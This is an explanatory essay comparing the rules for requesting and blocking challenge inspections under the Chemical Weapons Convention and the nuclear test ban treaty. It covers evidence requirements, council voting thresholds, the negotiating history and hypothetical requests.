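# Who can demand a challenge inspection, on what evidence, and who can stop it

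## What a challenge inspection is and what a request must pass

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, declared or not, made at the request of one member of a treaty. That member is the requesting state, and the member whose territory the inspectors enter is the inspected state. The inspectors work for the international organisation that administers the treaty and answer to neither state. Before they can set out, the request must meet the treaty's conditions. The treaty sets who may ask, what evidence the request must contain, and whether other governments can stop it.

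Two treaties have opposite rules on that last point. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and a challenge inspection under it goes ahead unless three quarters of an elected council vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (hereafter the test ban treaty) bans every nuclear explosion, and an inspection under it, called an on-site inspection, can begin only after 30 of the 51 members of its council have voted for it.

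### Why routine inspections do not suffice

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention ordinarily carry out routine inspections, which start from a list that the inspected state draws up itself. According to guidance from Britain's energy department, DESNZ, the country submits detailed declarations each year on plant sites that work with certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of the sites to check them. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative and counts over 5,500 inspections in more than 80 states between April 1997 and June 2014.

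Inspections of declared facilities are only as complete as the declarations. OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) reports about 1,300 inspections up to the end of 2002, at facilities that 51 member states had declared. A government with a secret nerve agent plant would leave it out of its declaration, and inspectors would not reach it however many declared plants they visited.

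Another gap is that the routine checks follow fixed schedules of chemicals, while the convention prohibits any toxic chemical that a state makes or keeps as a weapon, including substances that no chemist has yet synthesised. A new agent could therefore be banned but not covered by the checks. Trapp (2019), a chemist who advised the convention's negotiators and later worked in its secretariat for 13 years, explains this difference in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. He adds that chemistry does not lend itself to the strict accounting that inspectors apply to nuclear material, so most routine work is closer to risk assessment and spot checks.

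Routine visits are still useful. By Trapp's account they supply a baseline for later assessments of compliance, and they presumably push a cheat away from its declared plants, where the staff and equipment already are, towards a site that costs more to build and hide. Inspectors then need access to that site, and a challenge inspection can take them to any facility, declared or undeclared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, notes in its study of the subject. A challenge inspection also differs politically from a routine one, which accuses nobody, because it begins with one government telling the others that it thinks a fellow member may be cheating.

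The test ban treaty has no routine inspections, because a ban on explosions leaves members with hardly anything to declare. Instead, it has the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network whose data go to every member. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, gives the network's planned size as 337 facilities: 170 seismological stations, 80 radionuclide stations and 16 laboratories that detect radioactivity, 60 infrasound stations and 11 hydroacoustic stations. More than 90 per cent of the facilities now work, according to the Russian daily Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* ("What is the CTBT").

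A signal at these stations may still leave doubt about its cause. Under the treaty text reprinted in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the sole purpose of an on-site inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place and, as far as possible, to gather facts that might help identify who carried it out. The inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and the council can add another 70 days. Test ban inspectors therefore look for traces of one event, while a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may concern any breach of the convention, including an ongoing one.

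### The two treaties and their organs

Both treaties provide for the same three organs. A conference of all members meets every year and ranks above the other two. It elects an executive council, which takes decisions between conferences. A technical secretariat under a director-general does the practical work and supplies the inspectors. For chemical weapons, Trapp writes that the secretariat establishes facts, while the council oversees compliance from day to day and can tell a member to put a matter right by a certain date. In his account, the conference has final responsibility and can restrict a member's rights.

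The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force on 29 April 1997, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague implements it. The OPCW had 193 member states in November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* by the Russian news agency TASS. Its executive council has 41 members, who serve two-year terms. According to the OPCW, council seats are distributed by region, taking into account the chemical industry and political and security interests as well.

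The council's members are governments elected by other governments. In the November 2026 election, Russia failed to win a seat for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111. Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді* reported the figures and quoted Ukraine's foreign minister, who held that a state in breach of the convention cannot oversee how others apply it. A request for a challenge inspection would come before the same council, and its members would be unlikely to set such disputes aside.

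The legal position of the test ban treaty is much weaker. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and, thirty years later, is still not in force. It cannot take effect until all 44 states named in an annex ratify it. All of them had nuclear power or research reactors. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, gives 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, but nine of the required 44 are missing. According to the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. Britain and France are the only states with nuclear weapons whose ratifications still stand.

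For now, a preparatory commission and a provisional secretariat in Vienna are building up the monitoring network and training inspectors. There is no executive council yet, and the Arms Control Association notes that nobody can authorise an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect. No real vote on an inspection has therefore taken place, but governments have rehearsed the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's overview, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, mentions a tabletop exercise on 14 December 2023 that simulated decisions about inspections. Such an exercise can show whether delegates understand the procedure and can meet its deadlines, but it gives little indication of how they would vote with an alliance or a trade agreement at stake.

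The Korea Times reports that the United States and Russia threatened late in 2025 to resume nuclear testing, and that President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny. The treaty cannot enter into force without these three countries, so the right to an inspection would apply to all of them from its first day. At present, no government can invoke that right against any of them.

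### From the request to the review

A request must satisfy the rules on who may ask and on evidence. It also faces a vote in the council and a later review that can end in a penalty.

Under both treaties, any member can request an inspection without the support of another government at this stage. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows requests for any facility or location on another member's territory or under its control. The test ban treaty also covers its members' territory, as well as areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Both treaties encourage consultation and clarification first, in which one state asks another, directly or through the organisation, to explain a suspicious matter, but neither requires this before a request.

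Under Article IX, the request must contain "all appropriate information" that gave rise to the concern, but the phrase doesn't specify what kind of information. The test ban treaty is narrower and requires a request to be based on data from the International Monitoring System, technical information from a state's own monitoring methods, such as satellites (the treaties call these methods "national technical means"), or both. The director-general checks that the request is complete and, if necessary, helps the requesting state put it in order.

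In April 2020 the US State Department claimed that Russia had conducted nuclear tests with some explosive yield. According to NTI, it gave no details except that it dated the tests after 1996, and Russia denied the claim. Such an accusation can go into a government report, but it could not serve as an inspection request under the test ban treaty, which calls for a place, an estimated time and the evidence itself.

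The request then goes to the executive council, where the two treaties apply different rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red-light filter, under which the inspection goes ahead unless a stated majority of the council votes to stop it. The test ban treaty uses a green-light vote, under which the inspection goes ahead only if a stated number of council members vote for it. The red-light filter is easier for the requesting state, though its name can suggest the opposite. Council members who abstain, stay away or are undecided do nothing to stop an inspection under a red-light filter, but under a green-light vote they do not count towards the number the requesting state needs.

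If the request passes, the inspected state must let the inspectors in. Under rules called managed access, the state may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, e.g. by restricting entry to part of a site. If it does so, it must make every reasonable effort to show the inspectors by other means that it complies with the treaty.

In the last step, the review, the inspectors report what they found and how much access they had, and the council considers whether the inspected state broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right. Either state can be penalized. Under Article IX, the council examines whether a state that abused the right should bear some of the cost of the inspection. CTBTO's text of the test ban treaty also allows the council to suspend a state's right to request inspections, or its right to sit on the council, if its request was frivolous or abusive. A request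 is frivolous or abusive when it lacks serious grounds or serves some purpose other than checking compliance.

It is not entirely clear who decides whether a state has violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Trapp recalls that some of the convention's negotiators saw judging compliance as a matter for each state, while others expected the council to do it. He infers from the voting rules that the council has the power to decide. In either case, inspectors supply the facts and governments draw the conclusion, so a state may obtain an inspection without having its accusation upheld.

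### What can go wrong with a filter

Because the council can hardly ever stop a request, the inspected state is exposed to abusive ones. A hostile neighbour could request repeated inspections to disrupt a factory, cast public suspicion on a rival, or get trained observers into a defence laboratory that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. Managed access reduces the last danger but cannot undo the disruption, and a penalty comes only after the preparations have begun or the visit is over.

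A strict filter has the opposite fault. If an inspection needs a set number of votes, a cheating state can avoid it without persuading anyone of its innocence, as long as enough council members prefer to stay out of the matter. A state with many allies, or with large loans and contracts to hand out, can arrange this more easily than a small one, so the filter protects the members that others may have most reason to worry about.

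A third difficulty with both rules is that the council can filter only the requests that states make. The requesting state has to accuse another government openly, may have to reveal how it obtained its information, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention asked for a challenge inspection in its first 24 years, even though its voting rule favours the state that asks. Since there were no well-founded requests in those years either, the absence of abusive ones is poor evidence that the red-light filter or the threat of penalties deters them. Despite the lack of requests, the secretariat has had to stay prepared to conduct an inspection, and its readiness was on the council's agenda in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025).

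## Who may ask and what evidence the request must contain

Only a member state can request an inspection under either treaty. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives this right to each "State Party", as does Article IV of the test ban treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The technical secretariat receives and processes requests and prepares the inspection, but it cannot make a request itself. If an analyst in Vienna notices a suspicious signal, the data go to every member, but a government has to make the request.

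The test ban secretariat has no power to recommend or state any conclusion about a member's compliance, according to *Article IV*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of an official US commentary on the treaty. The chemical weapons secretariat can say slightly more. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), two researchers at VERTIC, a London centre for work on treaty verification, note in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that it must inform its council of doubts or ambiguities about compliance.

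The negotiators of the test ban treaty, who met in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, considered a stronger secretariat. At the end of 1995 they had still not decided whether members, the organisation or both should be able to request an inspection, according to the history of the talks by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Israel wanted the secretariat to have the primary right, although a member could still submit a request with its evidence. It feared that hostile neighbours would demand frequent inspections of its nuclear facility at Dimona. International staff would presumably have had less reason to do so.

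The proposal probably failed for two reasons. Israel combined it with ten days of compulsory consultation and a two-thirds vote in the council, while the United States wanted simple decisions and inspectors on site quickly. The proposal also conflicted with the majority view that judging compliance is a political matter for governments. A secretariat that requested an inspection would in effect have accused one of the members that fund it and appoint its head, but it would also have spared a suspicious government from making the accusation itself.

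Article IV gives all members the right to request an inspection, whatever their technical and financial capabilities. But a government that cannot interpret seismic data is unlikely to notice an event worth asking about. This problem led to a dispute over the International Data Centre, the part of the secretariat that processes the monitoring network's data. The United States wanted the centre to pass on the data and leave all interpretation to governments, but UNIDIR observes that very few of them could analyse so much material in time. Most delegations objected, and Germany was the first Western ally to do so publicly. Under the compromise of May 1996, the centre screens the data by international criteria, filters them by a member's own criteria and gives some technical help. A small state can therefore prepare a request, but it depends on the centre far more than the United States would.

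The United States also suggested that states could investigate suspicious events in international waters on their own. The G-21, the group of non-aligned states at the talks, insisted that only the organisation should inspect there. Under the treaty, members therefore request an inspection on the high seas just as they would on another state's territory.

### The required contents

The requesting state sends its request to the executive council and the director-general at the same time. Part X, paragraph 4, of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which FAS reproduces, lists the minimum contents of a request for a challenge inspection. Part II, paragraph 41, of the test ban treaty's Protocol lists them for an on-site inspection.

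| Item | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| State | The inspected state and, if the site is on another state's soil, the host state | The inspected state or states |
| Place | Size and type of the site; the point of entry for the inspectors | Approximate location of the event; proposed boundaries of the inspection area |
| Time | No separate item | Estimated time of the event |
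| Suspicion | The possible breach, with a specification | The event and its probable environment, e.g. underground or under water |
| Evidence | All appropriate information that gave rise to the concern | All data behind the request |
| Earlier consultation | No separate item | Its results, or the reason for doing without it |
| Observer | Name, if the requesting state sends one | Personal details, if the requesting state proposes one |

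The lists differ mainly because a chemical weapons request concerns a site, while a test ban request concerns an event. On the OPCW's request forms, the requesting state gives the site's perimeter, with its exact geographic position, but gives a name and address only if it knows them. A government that has a satellite picture of a building but doesn't know who runs it could still complete the forms.

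An inspection request under the test ban treaty must concern an explosion that has already happened. Germany and Sweden wanted the ban to cover imminent preparations for a test as well. After they gave this up, Germany proposed that members at least be able to raise "apparently imminent non-compliance" in consultations and in the council. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), written soon after the talks, this proposal was dropped too. A government that sees a rival drilling a test shaft can ask for an explanation, but it has no grounds for an inspection unless it suspects an explosion.

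The evidence requirement is less strict when a member alleges that someone has used chemical weapons. *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, states that such a request "should" include the listed information "to the extent possible", whereas a request for an ordinary challenge inspection "shall contain at least" the items above. The difference makes sense because a government under attack may know little beyond the casualties' symptoms.

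### No standard of proof

Neither treaty sets a standard of proof for requests, such as the "probable cause" that American police need for a search warrant. Both treaties require members to refrain from unfounded requests, but neither defines "unfounded". A government whose only evidence was a single blurred photograph could satisfy the Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to provide "all appropriate information" by attaching that photograph.

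The director-general checks only whether the request is complete, e.g. whether it names a point of entry or estimates the time of the explosion, not whether the accusation is true. Under the test ban treaty, an incomplete request delays the secretariat's preparations, which begin only once the request is complete. The council must still decide within 96 hours of receiving the original version, as FAS points out.

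Before the test ban council votes, the director-general must also give it any further data from the monitoring network, anything other members provide about the event, and any other information that he or she considers relevant or that the council requests. The council could learn, for example, that the nearest stations recorded nothing at the time in question. It would then have to decide what that meant, because the secretariat is not allowed to do so.

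Each government on the test ban council can, in effect, set its own standard of proof, and some may set it very high. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences, which conceded that the council might demand so much evidence that no inspection ever takes place. A weak case has a much better chance of leading to an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose own council needs a three-quarters majority to stop one.

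### The dispute over national technical means

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not restrict where the information in a request comes from, so a government could rely on a defector's word. The test ban treaty's negotiators argued about sources from the start and settled the matter only at the very end.

Delegations meant different things by "national technical means", which was part of the difficulty. Some meant only instruments like those in the International Monitoring System, such as a state's own seismic stations. Others included specialist satellites and intercepted communications. The broadest sense, as the Acronym Institute describes it, included whistleblowers, leaks and spies, whose reports other governments may be unable to check.

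The United States wanted to allow inspection requests to use information of any kind. It cited Iraq, whose well-developed nuclear programme came to light in 1991, as proof that nobody should rely on a multilateral system alone. Together with Russia and most European states, it also argued that a cheat could calculate what the monitoring network was likely to miss but could not know what other governments might see. The United States had a domestic reason too, since the Senate would have to approve ratification, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were expected to refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable unless it clearly allowed them to use their own sources. The American ambassador, Ledogar, therefore called the issue a treaty-breaker. Criticism of the verification system still became a major part of the Senate opposition in October 1999.

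China and Pakistan opposed any use of national technical means to obtain an inspection, and both said they had been victims of false American intelligence. China called such means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and its ambassador, Sha Zukang, complained of a self-appointed world police. Their opposition reflected a reasonable worry about equality, because only a few states own advanced surveillance systems and they can choose whom to watch. China wanted the International Monitoring System to have its own satellites, paid for by all members, but most delegations thought this too expensive. Pakistan accepted that an accused state might use national data to defend itself, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such data are too unreliable to consider.

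Russia accepted data from instruments similar to the monitoring network's own, but wanted the treaty to exclude intercepted communications and human sources, which it regarded as espionage. Many non-aligned states were also less strict than China and would have tolerated national data that the network could confirm.

Several governments looked for a compromise. France proposed that a request could rest on either monitoring network data or national data, but that the two should carry different weight, and some drafts tied the council's voting rule to the type of evidence. South Africa suggested that the treaty organisation should evaluate national data objectively. This would have partly met China's complaint, but the United States would have had to show sensitive material to international staff and give them a say in whether it was convincing. Iran's draft treaty of February 1996 allowed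 requests based only on the monitoring network, with other information as a supplement. The United States rejected all these ideas, arguing that they would not satisfy its intelligence agencies or the Senate.

The chairman of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, settled the matter in his draft of 28 June 1996, and the wording is now paragraph 37 of Article IV. A request may be based on data from the monitoring network, on "any relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or on both. The state must have obtained the information from national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". To reassure China, Pakistan and others, Ramaker stated for the record in August that verification would be based on objective information and would respect members' sovereignty.

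Russia understood the reference to international law to exclude espionage, but paragraph 37 does not mention spies or intercepts. Another paragraph of Article IV adds "respect for the sovereignty of States" to the principles governing national technical means, though according to the US commentary in FAS, this creates no further constraint. An agent's report is probably not "technical information" in any case. An intercepted telephone call is harder to classify, and the council could spend much of its 96 hours arguing about it. A government may still use a secret source to learn where to look, then base its request on a seismic recording or a satellite image.

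The United States may gain less from its legal victory than the effort suggests. A government requesting an inspection must still persuade other council members, who will probably trust data from the common network more readily than material that one state has collected and selected. It may also be unwilling to reveal what its satellites can see. The treaty partly addresses this by letting a member have a national monitoring station certified to the network's standards and designated a "cooperating national facility". The data centre can then call on the station's data when the council considers a request, which helps with seismic stations but hardly with spy satellites.

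### Consultation and clarification

Neither treaty requires a state to consult before requesting an inspection, but a state that receives a question from another member must answer it. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives it 10 days to reply and requires it to explain how its answer resolves the doubt. A member can also send its question through the council, and the same 10-day limit applies. If the answer is inadequate, the council can ask for further clarification and have the director-general convene a group of experts to examine the available information. If the doubt is still unresolved after 60 days, the member can request a special session of the conference.

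The test ban treaty allows only 48 hours for a reply to such a question. If a member requests an inspection on another state's territory, the director-general must immediately ask that state for an explanation, whether or not anyone has consulted it before. The state has 72 hours to reply. The council considers the request during that time, so a state that uses all 72 hours leaves the council about a day to study the answer. A state that replies slowly also risks the council approving an inspection that a prompt explanation would have made unnecessary. If the explanation satisfies the requesting state, it can withdraw its request.

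China, India, Israel and Pakistan had wanted compulsory consultation before the council could consider a request. The main objection was that consultation would take time, and evidence of an explosion disappears. China's own experts estimated that xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can escape from an underground test, is gone after two weeks. Aftershocks die away, and the state responsible can remove debris or alter roads. Pakistan replied that a well-camouflaged test might release hardly any gas and cause negligible aftershocks, so there was little point in hurrying. That may be true when a state hides its test very carefully, but a delay would also protect states that had been careless.

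According to an internal summary of the talks quoted by Chalmers and Wingo, most delegations accepted compulsory consultation as long as it did not unduly delay the council or the inspection. In line with this view, the final text requires the director-general to seek an explanation but does not make the council wait for it.

A similar concern about delay had come up in the talks on chemical weapons. In July 1991 the United States, which had once demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", proposed a slow procedure. Canada, France, Germany and the Netherlands opposed any weakening of the right, and news of how Iraq had evaded nuclear inspectors strengthened the case for wide powers. A compulsory 10-day exchange of letters would have given a government time to empty a laboratory before the inspectors set out.

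In practice, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have often preferred to raise concerns privately. Britain reported in 2003 that it had raised possible omissions in declarations and other concerns with several states, always informally and in confidence. Some resolved the matter by submitting a corrected declaration, and some invited British officials to visit the facility. Britain added that it would not wait for consultations if a concern was serious and urgent enough for a challenge inspection.

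Formal questions under Article IX have produced less. In 2021 a group of 45 states asked Russia to explain what it had done about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with Novichok, a nerve agent. Russia questioned whether anyone had poisoned him with Novichok, circulated confidential correspondence and asked questions of its own. Its reply gave the 45 states no reason to drop their suspicions. Chalmers and Wingo conclude that building confidence behind the scenes is easier than resolving a concern in public.

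The test ban treaty puts some indirect pressure on a state to consult before requesting an inspection, because the request must include the results of any consultation or explain why there was none. A council member that opposes the request could object that the requesting state had not made "every effort" to clarify the matter, as Article IV urges it to do "whenever possible". There is no agreed guidance on what this requires. A working group in Vienna began drafting procedures and model letters in 2002 but shelved the work a year later.

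### A request about Lop Nur

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020. China's test site is at Lop Nur, in Xinjiang. Nobody can request an inspection there until the treaty enters into force, but paragraph 41 of the Protocol shows what the United States would have had to include in a written request.

It would have had to name China, estimate the time and location of the explosion, say whether it was underground, and draw the boundaries of the inspection area. It would also have had to report what China had said in any consultations or explain why it had not consulted China. A government that believes its own accusation should be able to provide all this fairly easily. It would also have had to attach all the data behind the request, which is harder.

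If the International Monitoring System had recorded a suitable event, the United States could have cited data that every other member could examine. The negotiators had improved coverage of the area in 1996 by agreeing to move a station in Kazakhstan closer to the Chinese border. Even so, a seismic recording might not settle much. Britain has argued that no remote method can show beyond doubt that an underground event was man-made and nuclear. The absence of a clear signal would be good evidence against a large test but poor evidence against a very small one. According to the US National Academy of Sciences, a state that wanted to be 90 per cent confident of evading the seismic network would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive.

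Without usable data from the network, the United States could have based its request on data from its own seismic stations or satellites, which paragraph 37 allows, but it would have had to show that data to the other members. If the accusation had rested mainly on an intercepted conversation or an agent's report, Russia could have objected that the request was inadmissible, and China would have agreed.

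Paragraphs 34 to 38 of Article IV set no deadline, so a request in 2026 about an explosion in 2020 would not legally be too late. By then, however, the xenon and the aftershocks would be long gone. An underground cavity and some radioactivity can last for years, but China was still testing at Lop Nur in the 1990s, so the inspectors would have to distinguish the traces of a small explosion in 2020 from those of the earlier tests. That would probably require drilling, which needs another vote in the council.

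## The Chemical Weapons Convention: an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it

Once a government has filed a complete request for a challenge inspection, nobody has to approve it. Under Article IX, paragraphs 13 to 18, of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a very large majority.

### The twelve hours

Before filing a request for a challenge inspection, a government may ask the director-general whether inspectors are available, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), by the chairman of the committee that negotiated the convention in Geneva. If they are not, the government can wait until they are before revealing its suspicion.

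The request then goes to the council and the director-general at the same time, so that the secretariat can prepare while the council deliberates. Preparations begin as soon as the director-general has confirmed that the request is complete. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only inspectors specially designated for challenge inspections may take part. To stop the inspection, the council must vote against it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The council keeps the case under consideration after that, but its deliberations "shall not delay the inspection process".

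If the council votes to stop the inspection, preparations end and the request lapses. Otherwise the director-general issues the team's mandate, which must conform with the request. Article IX gives the council no power to narrow a request, for example by removing one building.

The director-general must separately send the request to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry. For a team due at six on Tuesday evening, that means by six that morning, nine hours after the council's deadline. The state may well find out sooner, because it or a friendly government may sit on the council. The chairman's note partly deals with this by letting the requesting state withhold the location of the site until 12 hours before the team arrives. (The note has "inspected" instead of "requesting" here, evidently by mistake.) Council members may therefore have to vote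 on a request that gives the country and the type and size of the site, but not its location. Withholding the location makes it harder for the accused state to clean up, but it also makes it harder for the council to recognise a pretext.

The council's deadline for stopping an inspection passes well before the inspected state must give inspectors access. According to the Conference on Disarmament note, the state normally has up to 48 hours to prepare, and up to 120 if it cannot open the requested area sooner for reasons unrelated to the convention. Delegations' opening positions had ranged from a few hours to 144, and there was talk of six months.

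The council's 41 member governments have only twelve hours to stop an inspection, and their delegates need instructions from capitals where it may be the middle of the night. The council has also generally worked by consensus, according to the OPCW. Both facts help the requesting state, because a delegate without instructions will probably not vote and a council that looks for consensus will probably run out of time.

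### The three grounds for stopping an inspection

Under paragraph 17, the council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of this Convention". Article IX does not define "frivolous" or "abusive", so council members would have to rely on their ordinary meaning and on the neighbouring paragraphs.

A request is presumably frivolous if the government making it cannot seriously suspect a breach, for example if the request is based on a photograph that everyone knows was taken in another country. A request based on a sincere suspicion would not be frivolous, even if there was little evidence to support it.

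Whether a request is abusive depends on its purpose. Paragraph 8 allows challenge inspections for the sole purpose of clarifying possible non-compliance with the convention. A government that alleged nerve gas production at a rival's missile factory to get a look at the missiles would be abusing the right. So would one that demanded a fourth inspection of a pesticide plant, after three had found nothing, to gain an advantage in a trade dispute. An abusive request may come with respectable evidence, and the council would have only 12 hours to infer the motive from the circumstances.

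A request is beyond the convention's scope if it concerns something the convention does not cover, such as a suspected uranium enrichment plant. The word "clearly" leaves doubtful cases to the inspectors. For example, the convention allows the police to use tear gas against rioters but bans it as a method of warfare, so a request about tear gas shells in an army depot would be arguable and therefore not clearly out of scope. In paragraph 17 "clearly" qualifies only this ground, but the chairman's note puts the word before all three. On his reading, the council could stop a request on any of the grounds only in the most obvious cases.

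Doubt about the evidence is not a ground for stopping an inspection. Paragraph 9 requires member states to refrain from "unfounded" requests, but the word does not appear in paragraph 17, which sets out the council's grounds for refusal. A council member that finds a satellite picture unconvincing therefore has no proper reason to vote against the inspection, whose purpose is to settle such doubts.

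The wording may not restrain the council much. The council only has to "consider" a request frivolous, and Article IX neither requires it to give reasons nor provides for an appeal. A hostile majority could call weak evidence frivolous and stop the inspection. The requesting state's main protection is the number of votes needed to do this.

### Thirty-one votes out of 41

Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes. Ordinary decisions on matters of substance, such as telling a member to correct a breach, take only two thirds, or 28 votes.

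Trapp points out that the council calculates majorities from its full membership, whereas the conference of all members counts only those present and voting. If only 24 council members turned up at short notice, they could not stop the inspection even if they were unanimous. If the required three quarters were calculated from those present, 18 votes would be enough to stop it.

Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. But paragraph 17 does not remove their seats from the total, so "all its members" most naturally still means 41. The number of other members needed to save an inspection by not voting against it therefore depends on whether the two states sit on the council.

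| States in the dispute with a council seat | Members who may vote | Votes needed to stop the inspection | Members who can save it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 31 | 11 |
| One | 40 | 31 | 10 |
| Both | 39 | 31 | 9 |

To save the inspection, the members in the last column need only abstain or stay away.

The exclusion applies to both states but hurts only the inspected state, which would certainly have voted to stop the inspection, while the requesting state would not have. A government that expects an accusation is therefore slightly better off if a reliable ally holds the council seat instead.

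The distribution of seats by region makes the threshold harder to reach than it looks. Western Europe and Others, a group that includes the United States and New Zealand, has 10 seats. Africa has 9, Asia 9, Latin America and the Caribbean 7 and Eastern Europe 5, and one seat rotates between Asia and Latin America. The seats outside the Western group therefore total 31, exactly the number of votes needed to stop an inspection. If the Western group refuses to stop one, every other member must vote to stop it. If the inspected state holds one of those 31 seats, only 30 votes remain, so the council cannot stop the inspection without a Western vote. Asia has the same power when it holds the rotating seat, but its members would probably find it harder to agree. In 2024–25 they included China, India, Iran, Japan, Pakistan and South Korea.

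### Where the filter came from

Cooper (1990), who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, wrote in *Inspections on Request* that challenge inspections were originally meant to be "rather dramatic measures of last resort". Negotiators had still not settled how easy they should be to obtain by the summer of 1991, when the United States retreated from its earlier demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere".

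Britain, Japan and Australia co-sponsored the American proposal of 15 July 1991 (Hansard, 1991). Ten days later a British member of parliament asked whether Britain still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal". The minister, Douglas Hogg, replied that "intrusive challenge inspections" would be essential, but he did not repeat the phrase. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban talks (Johnson, 2009), the three governments overruled strong objections from their own experts and sided with the United States for the sake of their alliance. China, India, Iran and Pakistan gave the proposal guarded approval.

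The committee's chairman then consulted all interested delegations and set out the results in a four-page working paper, the Conference on Disarmament's *Article 9, Procedure for challenge inspections* (1991), dated 11 October. The chairman also held consultations on the council's size, composition and voting, according to a Conference on Disarmament report. These subjects were linked because a government could hardly accept a voting rule without knowing who would vote.

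The chairman's explanatory note records that delegations disagreed widely about the council's role. Some wanted the secretariat to carry out every request without question, with no council involvement until the inspection had begun. Others feared excessive use of the right, and one group wanted a green-light vote, in which each inspection would need the approval of two-thirds of the council. In a council of 41, the requesting state would have needed 28 supporters, and 14 members could have prevented the inspection by doing nothing. A further group accepted that the council might stop an inspection, but only by consensus, so a single dissenting member could have ensured that it went ahead.

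The three-quarters rule is a compromise between these positions that favours the requesting state. That state needs 11 members not to oppose it, which is much closer to needing one than to needing 28 active supporters. The chairman justified the high majority and the short list of grounds by citing a sovereign state's right to request an inspection. He thought the rule would still protect the inspected state against clearly frivolous or abusive requests.

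Johnson attributes the wider bargain to Australia and Britain, two of the co-sponsors of the July proposal. Australia proposed a modified challenge inspection procedure that included British proposals for managed access and for deterring frivolous or hostile requests. The United States accepted it, and it went into the convention. It gave states that wanted strong verification a nearly automatic right to an inspection, while those that feared intrusion got the emergency vote in the council, managed access at the site and a review for abuse afterwards. Johnson does not attribute the three-quarters figure to either country.

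Australia submitted a complete draft of the convention on 12 March 1992, according to a list of papers in a Conference on Disarmament report, and Spain submitted a report on a trial challenge inspection on 5 June. The chairman's complete draft followed on 22 June. That text, the Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), already contained the three-quarters majority, the 12-hour limit and the same three grounds for stopping an inspection.

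The next revision, also by the Conference on Disarmament, left all of this in place but enlarged the council from 40 seats to 41 by giving Africa a ninth. Stopping an inspection now took 31 votes instead of 30, while 11 members could still save one if neither state had a seat. At the start of the 1992 session, most delegations had still favoured a council of about 30. With the same majority, 23 votes would have stopped an inspection and 8 members could have saved it. The proportions are almost the same, but it is probably easier to assemble and persuade 23 governments in half a day than 31.

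The rule is also very hard to change, because an amendment fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. A simpler procedure exists for technical changes to the annexes, but it does not apply to the part on challenge inspections.

### Two test cases

A small state on bad terms with nearly everyone might accuse its neighbour of making nerve agent at a fertiliser works, based on a satellite picture of some unmarked tanks and an anonymous letter. Neither state sits on the council. Even if 25 members disliked the requesting state enough to vote against its request at once, they would need six more votes from governments with no stake in the quarrel. Each of those governments would have to be ready by the evening to call the request frivolous or abusive. Some might think the accusation is merely unproven, which is not a ground for stopping the inspection. Others might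 hesitate because they could want an inspection themselves one day. The inspection would probably go ahead, and the neighbour would have to host it, even if it was innocent.

The outcome could be different if this was the state's fifth such request in a year. Members from every region might then agree that it was misusing the right, and the 31 votes needed to stop the inspection would be much easier to find. The council's vote can stop misuse that is obvious to almost everyone, but it is unlikely to stop a single weak request.

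A state with no seat on the council might make a strong request, backed by purchase records for nerve agent ingredients and soil test results, against a large exporter that has a seat and many allies. Forty members may vote. If the exporter's loans and contracts win it 28 votes, it has enough to carry any ordinary decision of substance, but it is three short of the 31 needed to stop the inspection. The inspection goes ahead if at least 10 members don't vote against it, and here 12 don't.

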